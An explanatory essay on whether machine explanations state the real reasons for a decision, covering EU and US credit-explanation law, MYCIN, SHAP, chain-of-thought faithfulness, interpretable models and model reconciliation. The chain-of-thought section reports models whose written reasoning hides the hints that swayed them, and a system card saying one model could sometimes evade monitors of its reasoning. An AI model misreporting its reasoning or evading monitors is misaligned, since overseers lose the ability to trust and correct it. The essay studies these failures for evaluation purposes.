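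An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is part of a product already under EU safety law, such as a medical device, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In aviation, EASA's proposed specifications are meant to incorporate the Act's high-risk requirements into the agency's own rules.

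### What a refused customer can ask

European data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation when a machine alone makes a significant decision about them. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) specified what that explanation must contain.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile-phone operator refused a woman (CK in the judgment) a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. She asked Dun & Bradstreet for "meaningful information about the logic involved", to which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles her. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weighting, and cited trade secrecy to avoid telling her more. The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which made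 the refusal even harder to understand.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received enough information. The authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had complied, although the company had told her nothing more, and she went back to court. An expert in that case concluded that she needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated by the same rule over a twelve-month period, so that she could check this information.

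The CJEU instead held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement. The company had to give an explanation however complex the calculation was.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell an applicant that two years at the same address, instead of six months, would have raised her score from 520 to 560, above the operator's minimum of 550. If she has lived there for two years, she knows to contest the six-month figure.

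CK might not have understood the expert's list, although she could have checked her score against it. She could understand the Court's kind of explanation but would have difficulty proving it false. Her separate right to see the personal data and correct any errors in them partly addresses this difficulty.

Trade secrets were the other obstacle. The Court held that a company relying on them must give the protected information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can also compare that information with what the company told the customer. Austria could not keep a general rule that denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

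The GDPR right covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws heavily on it. The right may not apply when a person actually weighs the score against other evidence.

### The right in Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. A person can ask the organisation that made a decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system on the Act's list of sensitive uses, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human made the final choice. It does not apply to systems for critical infrastructure,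 or where other EU law already provides the same right.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide written before the Omnibus, gives the date as 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the later dates as applying to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that reading, people have had the right since that date. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so an organisation could argue that it has no high-risk systems in the legal sense until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list. The safer course for an organisation is to answer such requests now.

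### How an American lender chooses its reasons

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send an *adverse action notice*, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the lender's minimum score is not specific enough.

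A credit score may depend on dozens of factors, so the lender has to select a few to give as reasons. The official commentary to Regulation B says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It accepts two methods of selection, and any other that gives similar results. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

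The table shows both methods for an invented applicant who scored 165 points when the pass mark was 200.

| Factor | His points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 55 | 5 | 75 | 25 |
| Debt relative to income | 25 | 45 | 20 | 48 | 23 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 35 | 15 | 36 | 16 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 38 | none | 36 | none |
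| Recent credit applications | 30 | 29 | none | 30 | none |
| Total | 165 | 202 | | 225 | |

Compared with people who barely passed, his main problems are his debt and his short time in the job. Compared with all applicants, his payment history comes first and his debt second. A lender that gave only two reasons could lawfully send him either pair, and he might respond quite differently to each. The lender can reduce this problem by giving all three reasons.

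His raw points would be a poor guide to why he was refused. He has only 30 points for recent applications, fewer than for payment history, but the average applicant also gets 30, so it would make no sense to give recent applications as a reason for refusing him.

People who narrowly passed are the more useful comparison for someone who wants to apply again. If he matched their averages for debt and time in the job, he would gain 35 points and reach exactly 200. He cannot learn this from the list of reasons, which contains no amounts. The kind of explanation the CJEU suggested would include the size of the change he needs.

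The reasons must come from factors that the lender scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason just because the applicant might find it odd. If the age of his car counted heavily against him, the notice must include it. The table relies on a simple scorecard that adds up separate points. But in many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution before ranking them.

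In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that a lender can't use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific reasons for a decision. It also took the view that ticking the nearest item on a sample form is not enough if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. Circulars are easier to revoke than regulations, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check that a circular is still in force before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it applies even if the circulars are withdrawn.

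### The duties compared

| Rule | Who receives the information | What it must or should contain | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance (non-binding; a condition for exemption) | The health professional using the software | Purpose, inputs, development and testing, and the known and unknown facts about this patient | Patient facts with each recommendation; the rest can be in the labelling |
| EASA objectives (guidance) | Pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers | Enough to judge whether the decision is appropriate, such as its goal, reasoning and data sources | Before, during or after the action, depending on urgency; more on request |
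| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The organisation using the system and the people overseeing it | Purpose, accuracy, limits and how to interpret the output | With the system, and available during use |
| GDPR, as read in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (in force) | The person whom an automated decision affects | Which personal data the organisation used, and how | On request, normally within a month |
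| AI Act, Article 86 (apparently from August 2026) | The person whom the decision affects, even if a human made it | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, after the decision |
| Regulation B (in force) | The credit applicant | The specific principal reasons, usually no more than four | Normally within 30 days of a complete application, or on request after the notice |

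## Checking that the reasons shown are the real ones

The CJEU requires an account of the procedure a company "actually applied", and Regulation B requires the factors a lender really scored. Both rules assume that someone can tell the real reasons for a recommendation from reasons that merely sound right. An explanation is *faithful* if it states what actually produced the recommendation. An unfaithful explanation can be sensible and well written, but it is dangerous because it leads the user to check the wrong thing.

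Suppose someone enters the vancomycin patient's weight in pounds in a field meant for kilograms. The program calculates the dose for a man of 176 kg instead of 80 kg and roughly doubles it. The explanation on the screen reads "Higher dose because kidney function is good." The nurse orders a new kidney test, which comes back normal, and she gives the drug. Without any explanation, she might have read through all the inputs and noticed the weight.

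A faithful explanation is most useful when the recommendation is bad. "Higher dose because weight is 176 kg" would have exposed the mistake at once. But the nurse can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it; she can only judge whether the reason is plausible. To check that the reason is the real one, someone has to know where the words or numbers in the explanation came from.

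### Rule traces in MYCIN

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on serious infections. It used if-then rules taken from specialists, many with a number up to 1 for how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. To reach a goal, such as identifying an organism, the program looked for rules that could settle it. If it was unknown whether a rule's condition was true, the program made finding out a new goal, and tried further rules or asked the doctor.

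According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that printed the code for the rule behind the program's current question, and the team realized that an English translation would help doctors too. Randall Davis then expanded the command in his work on TEIRESIAS, a companion program for inspecting and extending MYCIN's rules. He renamed it WHY and added a second command, HOW.

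Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, printed a sample consultation with MYCIN. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN then displays Rule 037, the rule it is trying to apply. It already has three facts about the organism: the result of a staining test, its rod shape, and its ability to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection also began outside the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to one family of gut bacteria. The doctor types WHY again and gets Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the organism.

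HOW works in the opposite direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the fact about oxygen, it cites Rule 027. When he asks about the staining test, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question he answered. This helps him find an answer he may have typed wrongly.

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands both read a record called the history tree, which stored every goal, the rules the program had tried for it, and the condition on which each unsuccessful rule had failed. WHY moved up one link towards the main goal, and HOW moved down a branch. MYCIN produced its explanations by translating the same rules it ran, so it could not cite a medical rule it had not used. Its account of how it selected rules was less reliable, because programmers had written that knowledge into the explanation routines by hand.

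### Why a true trace could still fail to explain

William Clancey discovered how little these traces explained when he used MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. One rule barred MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) points out that the rule omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. The trace shows only the age limit, whereas a doctor who knows the reason can decide to accept stained teeth if a seven-year-old has a deadly infection and no other drug will work.

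Some conditions in the rules were not medical evidence. One rule required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition kept the program from asking about alcoholism in a child, but a reader of the trace could easily mistake it for a risk factor.

The order of the questions was another problem. Doctors often have a reason for considering one cause before another, but MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when someone had entered them. A faithful explanation of why one question came before another would often have had to cite the rule numbers, which would not help a student learn how to reach a diagnosis.

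When the researchers asked doctors to justify rules they followed every day, the doctors often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. They had not been hiding their reasons. Clancey later regretted labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He thought a better title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) found the same gap in a program that calculated doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. When a user asked why the program was asking for the patient's blood calcium, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. Other traces mixed medical steps with bookkeeping, such as adding a condition to a list of "reasons of reduction". The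 programmer knew why calcium mattered, but the program could calculate the dose without that knowledge, so nobody had put it in.

His solution, XPLAIN, wrote the dosing program itself and kept a record of how it had done so. Swartout gave it causal facts, for example that low potassium and digitalis each make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm. He also gave it general principles, such as reducing the dose of a drug when the patient has a condition that adds to the drug's dangers. XPLAIN applied this principle to the facts to produce the instruction to reduce digitalis when potassium is low. When a user asked why the program asked for the potassium level, XPLAIN could give the whole argument, because it had used that argument to derive the instruction.

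A programmer could quickly have added a paragraph about potassium to the old program. But Swartout warned that a programmer can change the code and forget to update the paragraph, which then no longer describes what the program does. XPLAIN avoided this by deriving the code and the explanation from the same source. Its justifications were still only as sound as the medical facts Swartout had supplied, and its method only works in fields where experts can write such facts down.

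### Feature attribution and SHAP

Most modern prediction models learn from data and contain no rules to translate. *Feature attribution* scores each input by how much it moved the model's output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It adapts a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its members.

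Let *n* be the number of inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set *S* have this patient's values and the rest vary as they do in a reference group. The SHAP value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in output when input *i* joins the set. The first is a weight, which makes the result the average change over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

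Suppose a model predicts the risk of kidney damage from two inputs, a high dose and weak kidneys, and the reference is a patient with neither.

| Inputs set to this patient's values | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| High dose only | 20% |
| Weak kidneys only | 30% |
| Both | 60% |

Two inputs can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half. The high dose adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 20. Weak kidneys add 20 points if they come first and 40 if they come second, so their value is 30. The two values add up to the 50-point difference between this patient's risk and the reference patient's. This property is called *completeness*, and it is one reason people like the method.

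A normal dose would lower this patient's risk by 30 points, from 60% to 30%, but a doctor who reads "high dose: +20" may expect a drop of only 20. The SHAP value is smaller because it averages in the dose's effect on a patient with healthy kidneys, and this patient's kidneys aren't healthy.

The values also depend on the reference. On a ward where every patient has weak kidneys, the reference risk is already 30%. The high dose now gets all 30 remaining points and weak kidneys get none, although neither the model nor the patient has changed. Regulation B's two methods of choosing reasons compare the applicant with different groups, so they differ in the same way.

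Explanations can also disagree when inputs carry the same information. Suppose a model reads only a blood test for kidney function and predicts a risk of 60% if the result is bad and 20% if it is good, with half the patients in each group. The record also contains a kidney score calculated from that test, which the model ignores. For a patient with a bad result, one version of SHAP, which varies each input independently, gives the test 20 points and the score none. Another version accounts for the link between the two inputs and gives each 10 points, because knowing the score is as good as knowing the test. The second version fairly describes which facts predict the output, but correcting the score alone would not change that output.

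Attribution methods also disagree in practice. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that popular methods often ranked different features as most important for the same prediction, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between the methods.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, two training runs can produce equally accurate models, one relying mostly on the first input and the other mostly on the second. A faithful ranking must then differ between the models, and a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them unless it leaves open which input matters more. In a hospital, a routine update could therefore change the reasons on the screen without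 changing the model's accuracy.

A more basic limit applies to a single model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues studied methods, such as SHAP, that are complete and *linear*, meaning that the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sums of their attributions. They proved that an attribution from such a method can be compatible with almost any behaviour near the case in question, if the models can be complex enough. Someone who uses only the attribution to judge how the model would respond to a change may do no better than guessing.

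Two models that predict risk from dose alone can give the dose the same SHAP value but respond differently when it changes. Both predict a 10% risk at the reference dose of 1,000 mg a day and 30% at this patient's dose of 2,000 mg, so both give the dose a SHAP value of 20 percentage points. The risk rises in a straight line in the first model, while in the second it climbs to 40% at 1,500 mg and then falls. If the doctor reduces the dose to 1,800 mg, the first model's prediction drops to 26% and the second's rises to 34%.

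The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often, and it may be rare in real models. Attribution can still help a developer find inputs worth investigating. But entering a lower dose and looking at the new prediction is a safer way to find out what that dose would do. SHAP also doesn't account for what the user already knows, so its largest value may be for a fact she can already see.

### Reasoning that a language model writes out

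Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps in ordinary language, before they give an answer. It looks like a MYCIN trace, but MYCIN produced its traces by translating the rules it had run. A language model generates its reasoning word by word, as it does the answer, and the text may omit some of what influenced the result.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as an expert's supposed opinion. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that it did in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Measuring and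 curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the rates in the same experiments as 1–20%, perhaps because it counts individual settings instead of overall averages.

Young extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 runs with a written hint, the model switched to the hint's answer. Another language model judged that the reasoning credited the hint in 69.7% of these runs, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation.

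| Hint | Reasoning credited it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's hidden data | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The low rate for the professor's opinion matters to anyone who asks an assistant for advice. A doctor might mention that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia, and the assistant might agree and give reasons that don't mention the colleague. The doctor would then think she had two independent opinions when she had only one.

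These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher counts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, against 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Counting any mention of certain key phrases as acknowledgment raised the overall rate for the same runs to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. Many models apparently mentioned the professor but gave a different reason for their answer.

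A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's downloadable model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this systematic suppression, although answers to multiple-choice questions are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

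*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole approach, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. No short text can list everything that affected a calculation, and the steps it does list may have led to the answer. That is a good reason not to call every omission a false explanation. But the doctor still needs to know about her colleague's influence, whether omitting it makes the explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

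OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about what the model had done than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had a second model read the reasoning and answer questions about Astra's behavior, such as whether an added piece of information had affected its answer. Most of the decline came from shorter or nearly empty reasoning, and in several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared texts of similar length.

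The gap did not close in a test called "Health Queries: Patient Opinion". The added information shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Even so, Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than Sol's did. Readers would have learned more than before from the answers but less from the reasoning.

Astra can also answer harder questions than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and it is much better at following instructions about what its reasoning should look like. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade systems that monitor its reasoning, mostly in tests that told it to try. It did not seem able to hide the reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. If that holds, written steps are better evidence of how the model reached its answer on problems too hard to solve without them than on easy ones,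 where it could have reached the answer anyway.

Future models may write out less of what they compute. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which runs data through the same network layers repeatedly, allowing more calculation before each word. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until the reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its written reasoning.

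### Testing the reasons by changing the case

Anyone who can run the system again can test the reasons it gives without seeing inside it. Suppose a request mentions that the senior doctor usually prescribes drug A, and an AI assistant recommends A over drug B "because the patient's kidneys are weak".

The tester begins by changing the stated reason. She gives the patient healthy kidneys, leaves everything else alone and asks again. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so she repeats each version 20 times. The assistant recommends A in 19 runs of the original case and 18 runs with healthy kidneys. The patient's kidney function seems to have had little effect on the recommendation.

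Next she restores the detail about weak kidneys and deletes the sentence about the senior doctor, which the explanation didn't mention. Recommendations of Drug A drop to 7 runs out of 20. The doctor's habit was influencing the recommendation, and a faithful explanation would have included it. The hint experiments apply this test on a large scale.

Finally, she compares near-identical cases. She moves the patient's age from the end of the request to the beginning, and the assistant still recommends A but now gives the patient's age as the reason. At least one of the two explanations is probably wrong or incomplete, since nothing about the patient has changed.

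| Test | Warning sign | Harmless cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Change the stated reason | The recommendation stays the same | Another reason was sufficient by itself |
| Change an unstated input | The recommendation changes and the explanation doesn't mention why | Random variation between runs |
| Compare near-identical cases | The reasons change | The cases fall on either side of a real threshold |

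Removing a real reason may not change a recommendation if another reason is sufficient by itself, and testers can easily overlook this. If a patient has both an allergy to a drug and failing kidneys, removing the allergy from the record won't change the advice to avoid the drug, even though the allergy was a real reason for it. The tester has to remove both to see the recommendation change. The altered cases should also be realistic, because a model may respond strangely to a combination of facts that no patient could have.

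*Position* (2026) describes a systematic version of the first test. It builds a new case that changes the factor presented as decisive in a model's reasoning, then checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implied. The paper also proposes training models to pass this test. That could make their reasons more faithful, but the test would no longer be an independent check unless evaluators kept some kinds of case out of the training.

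*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* tests whether each step of written reasoning is necessary for the answer and whether it is sufficient. If the model can do without a step, that step may have played no part in reaching the answer, or it may be a real step that the model can easily reconstruct after it is deleted.

A nurse on a ward can't run these checks for each dose. The maker or the hospital has to test the system before anyone uses it and again after each update. Those tests estimate how often the reasons shown are the real ones. As with the accuracy figure from a validation study, the nurse can't tell from that rate which cases have the wrong reasons.

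### Rudin's case for models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people making high-stakes decisions should avoid this problem by using interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

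Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret and can draw on more than a hundred items of information, so a typing error in one of them is hard to catch. Journalists at ProPublica had fitted their own simple model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin thought this model might have been misleading because it did not properly capture how COMPAS uses age, but neither side could settle the matter without the formula.

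Rudin compared COMPAS with a model that fits in a few lines. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. A defendant can check every fact it uses, and the explanation is faithful because it is the model itself. Rudin believed that such models usually exist for data with meaningful columns, such as ages and test results, and that companies have little incentive to look for them when they can sell a secret formula.

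Critics accept much of this for records but doubt that it extends to images and language, where large neural networks have been far more successful. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that explain a label by showing similar parts of known examples. But the network still has to learn what counts as similar, and the user cannot inspect that the way she could inspect three rules.

Using a simple model does not guarantee that people will understand it or catch its errors. Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a linear model with hundreds of processed inputs may be no easier to understand than a neural network. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its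 output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

MYCIN's rules were open to inspection, but they left out why a child should not have tetracycline. Similarly, a judge can't learn from Rudin's three rules why a man of 20 is a higher risk than a man of 24, or whether that difference should affect sentencing.

Her argument is strongest for programs like the one that calculates the vancomycin dose. Its main step is a division that the screen can show in full, so nobody has to reconstruct its reasons afterwards. Language models can have some of this advantage. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which the model translates a question into a short program and a computer runs it to get the answer. A user can then check the actual calculation but still has to decide whether the program calculates the right thing. The method does not work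 for open-ended problems that nobody can write as a program, and for those the maker still has to test whether the stated reasons are real.

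## Modelling what a particular user already knows

The real reason for a recommendation may be something the user already knows. Telling a nurse "The kidney test is three days old" helps if she hasn't noticed the date, but not if she took the blood sample herself. To choose which true facts to show, a machine needs a *user model*, which represents what a person knows, believes and is likely to do.

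Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), made the listener's knowledge part of the definition of an explanation. In an example they borrowed from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, Mr Johansson has lung cancer. If the listener knows that asbestos causes cancer but not where he worked, the explanation is that he spent years in asbestos manufacturing. If she knows about his job but not that asbestos causes cancer, the explanation is the link between the two.

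Their definition starts from all the situations the listener considers possible. A fact explains an event to her under four conditions:

- The event happens in all of those situations, so she accepts that it happened.
- Wherever the fact is true, it is sufficient to cause the event.
- No part of the fact would be enough by itself.
- She thinks the fact could be true or false, so it would be news to her.

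Suppose a forest has burned down, which takes either two lit matches or a lightning strike. An investigator thinks that one or both of two suspects may have dropped a match. Naming both suspects explains the fire to her, but naming only one doesn't, because his match may have gone out and lightning may have started the fire. If she had already ruled out every cause except these two suspects, she would know that both had dropped matches and would need no explanation.

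Halpern and Pearl also allow partial explanations. "Victoria went to the Canary Islands" doesn't fully explain her tan, since the islands may have been cloudy and she may have used a tanning salon. If the listener thinks there is a 0.9 probability that it was sunny, the explanation has a "goodness" of 0.9. A machine can use this measure to leave out what the listener will assume anyway.

This definition takes the listener's beliefs as given, but a machine has to estimate them. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) points out that Halpern and Pearl do not discuss whether the explainer's beliefs about the listener are adequate. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) adds a speaker to Halpern and Pearl's uncertain listener, drawing on research into ordinary conversation.

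### Asking trainers what trainees believe

The most direct way to build a user model is to ask people who teach the job. For Vista, a 1990s system that helped flight engineers in Houston monitor the Space Shuttle's engines, NASA's trainers described trainees' beliefs using Bayesian networks.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities. An arrow from one quantity to another means the first directly influences the second. Each quantity has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. When someone enters an observed value for one quantity, the network updates the probabilities of all the others.

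Suppose a gauge shows low pressure in a fuel tank. In the expert's network, two faults have arrows pointing to the reading: "leak", which has a probability of 1%, and "faulty sensor", which has a probability of 4%. Assume that either fault always produces a low reading and nothing else does. The gauge will then read low 4.96% of the time, and the probability of a leak when it does is 1 ÷ 4.96, or about 20%. A trainee who has never considered sensor faults has only the leak in her network, so she is certain that the tank is leaking.

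Continuing to fire a damaged engine can destroy the Shuttle, and shutting it down too early can force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean. The trainee needs to be told that the sensor may be wrong, but the expert already knows this. NASA's real networks included detailed knowledge of how sensors fail. For example, an expert will distrust a reading that rises when the quantity it measures can only fall.

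*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995, online 2013) describes how the trainers built the trainee networks. Predicting a trainee's actions directly would have meant analysing a great many situations, so the trainers found it easier to start with the expert network, remove the distinctions and connections that trainees at a given level did not know, and then revise the probabilities.

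The networks predicted only a trainee's beliefs, so the researchers had to predict her actions separately. One method was to assume that she would choose the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A more cautious method was to assume only that she was more likely to choose an action the better it looked to her. Trainers also described how a novice's preferences differed from an experienced operator's.

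Horvitz and Barry report that the trainee networks behaved like users at some level of training, but give no figures for how closely. They were concerned about the effort needed to build such models, and thought them more useful for training than for live missions, where only experts made the decisions. The networks represented levels of training, so they could not show that a particular trainee already knew about faulty sensors.

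### Model reconciliation

If a machine has a model of the user's beliefs, it can search for the facts that would change her view of a recommendation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University developed this method for machines that make plans (*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, 2017). A planning model contains the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs. The best plan in the machine's model may look wasteful or impossible in the user's. In *model reconciliation*, the machine looks for the fewest corrections to the user's model that would make its plan the best one there too.

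Suppose a rescue robot recommends a detour that takes 7 minutes. Its commander expects it to use the main corridor, which takes 4. Their models differ on three facts.

| Fact | Commander's model | Robot's model | Best route in her model if she learns only this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | Clear, cost 4 | Blocked by rubble | Detour, cost 7 |
| Lift | Working, cost 9 | Broken | Main corridor, cost 4 |
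| Hole in the east wall | No hole | Open, cost 10 | Main corridor, cost 4 |

The search starts with the commander's uncorrected model, in which the corridor is best, and then tries each correction alone. Adding the rubble makes the detour the best route in her model, so the search stops and the robot says only "Rubble is blocking the main corridor." If the lift route had a cost of 6 in her model, she would have expected the robot to take the lift after learning about the rubble, and the robot would have had to mention the broken lift too.

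The search tries smaller sets of corrections before larger ones, so the first explanation that works is the shortest. To save time, it begins with corrections that affect an action in either the machine's plan or the one the user expects. But it has to solve a new planning problem to check each set, and the number of sets doubles with every extra difference, from 8 sets for three differences to 1,024 for ten.

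In one test problem about stacking blocks, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The saving in length also varied. The shortest explanations contained one to three facts in the blocks and planetary-rover problems with ten differences, and four or five facts in delivery problems with only five. A faster version of the search, which replaced the full check with simpler ones, stopped after three facts in two delivery problems where five were necessary, so the user would still have seen a better plan than the machine's.

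Several explanations may tie for the shortest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value some corrections more than others even when the corrections are equivalent under the theory.

The shortest explanation can also stop working when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, but the user doesn't know about either requirement. Tucking in the arm also makes the robot crouch. "The arm must be tucked in before moving" is enough to explain the plan. If the user later learns that the robot must also crouch, the plan will seem to lack a step. A slightly longer explanation avoids this by telling her that the robot must crouch and that tucking in the arm makes it do so. The researchers call an explanation *monotonic* if no later correction to the user's understanding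 can invalidate it.

### When the user is right and the machine is wrong

Model reconciliation usually treats the machine's model as the truth. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020), which presents another way to find the shortest explanation, explicitly assumes that the machine's model is correct and complete and that only the user's can contain errors. This is risky. The nurse with the vomiting patient believes his kidneys may be failing, but the dosing program has a normal test from Monday, so a program built on this assumption would try to correct her.

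The nurse could use the same comparison to correct the program. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), the user's model is her estimate of the machine's model, which may differ from her own beliefs about the world. The nurse knows about the vomiting but may wrongly assume that the program's calculation includes it. "Fluid loss not included" corrects that assumption without disputing anything she knows about the patient.

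*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead lets the user ask why the plan does not do something else, and turns her question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. The commander could ask for a plan that uses the main corridor and find that there isn't one. The machine does not have to infer which alternative she has in mind, but she has to spend time asking.

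### Do people explain plans this way?

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports two small studies that tested the idea with maps of a building after a disaster. In the first, 22 participants played a robot and explained 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Those who only had to show that the route was possible and the best available tended to mark every difference between the maps. When the researchers also asked for as little information as possible, most explanations were the shortest that would work.

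In the second study, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best. They gained 50 points for a correct judgment, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation they asked for. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly.

The robot could also avoid explaining itself by choosing a route that already looked best on the participant's map. These routes had an average path cost of 16 and needed no corrections, while the robot's own best routes averaged a path cost of 5.5 and 2.5 corrections. The averages come from different sets of maps, but they suggest that meeting a user's mistaken expectations can raise path cost considerably.

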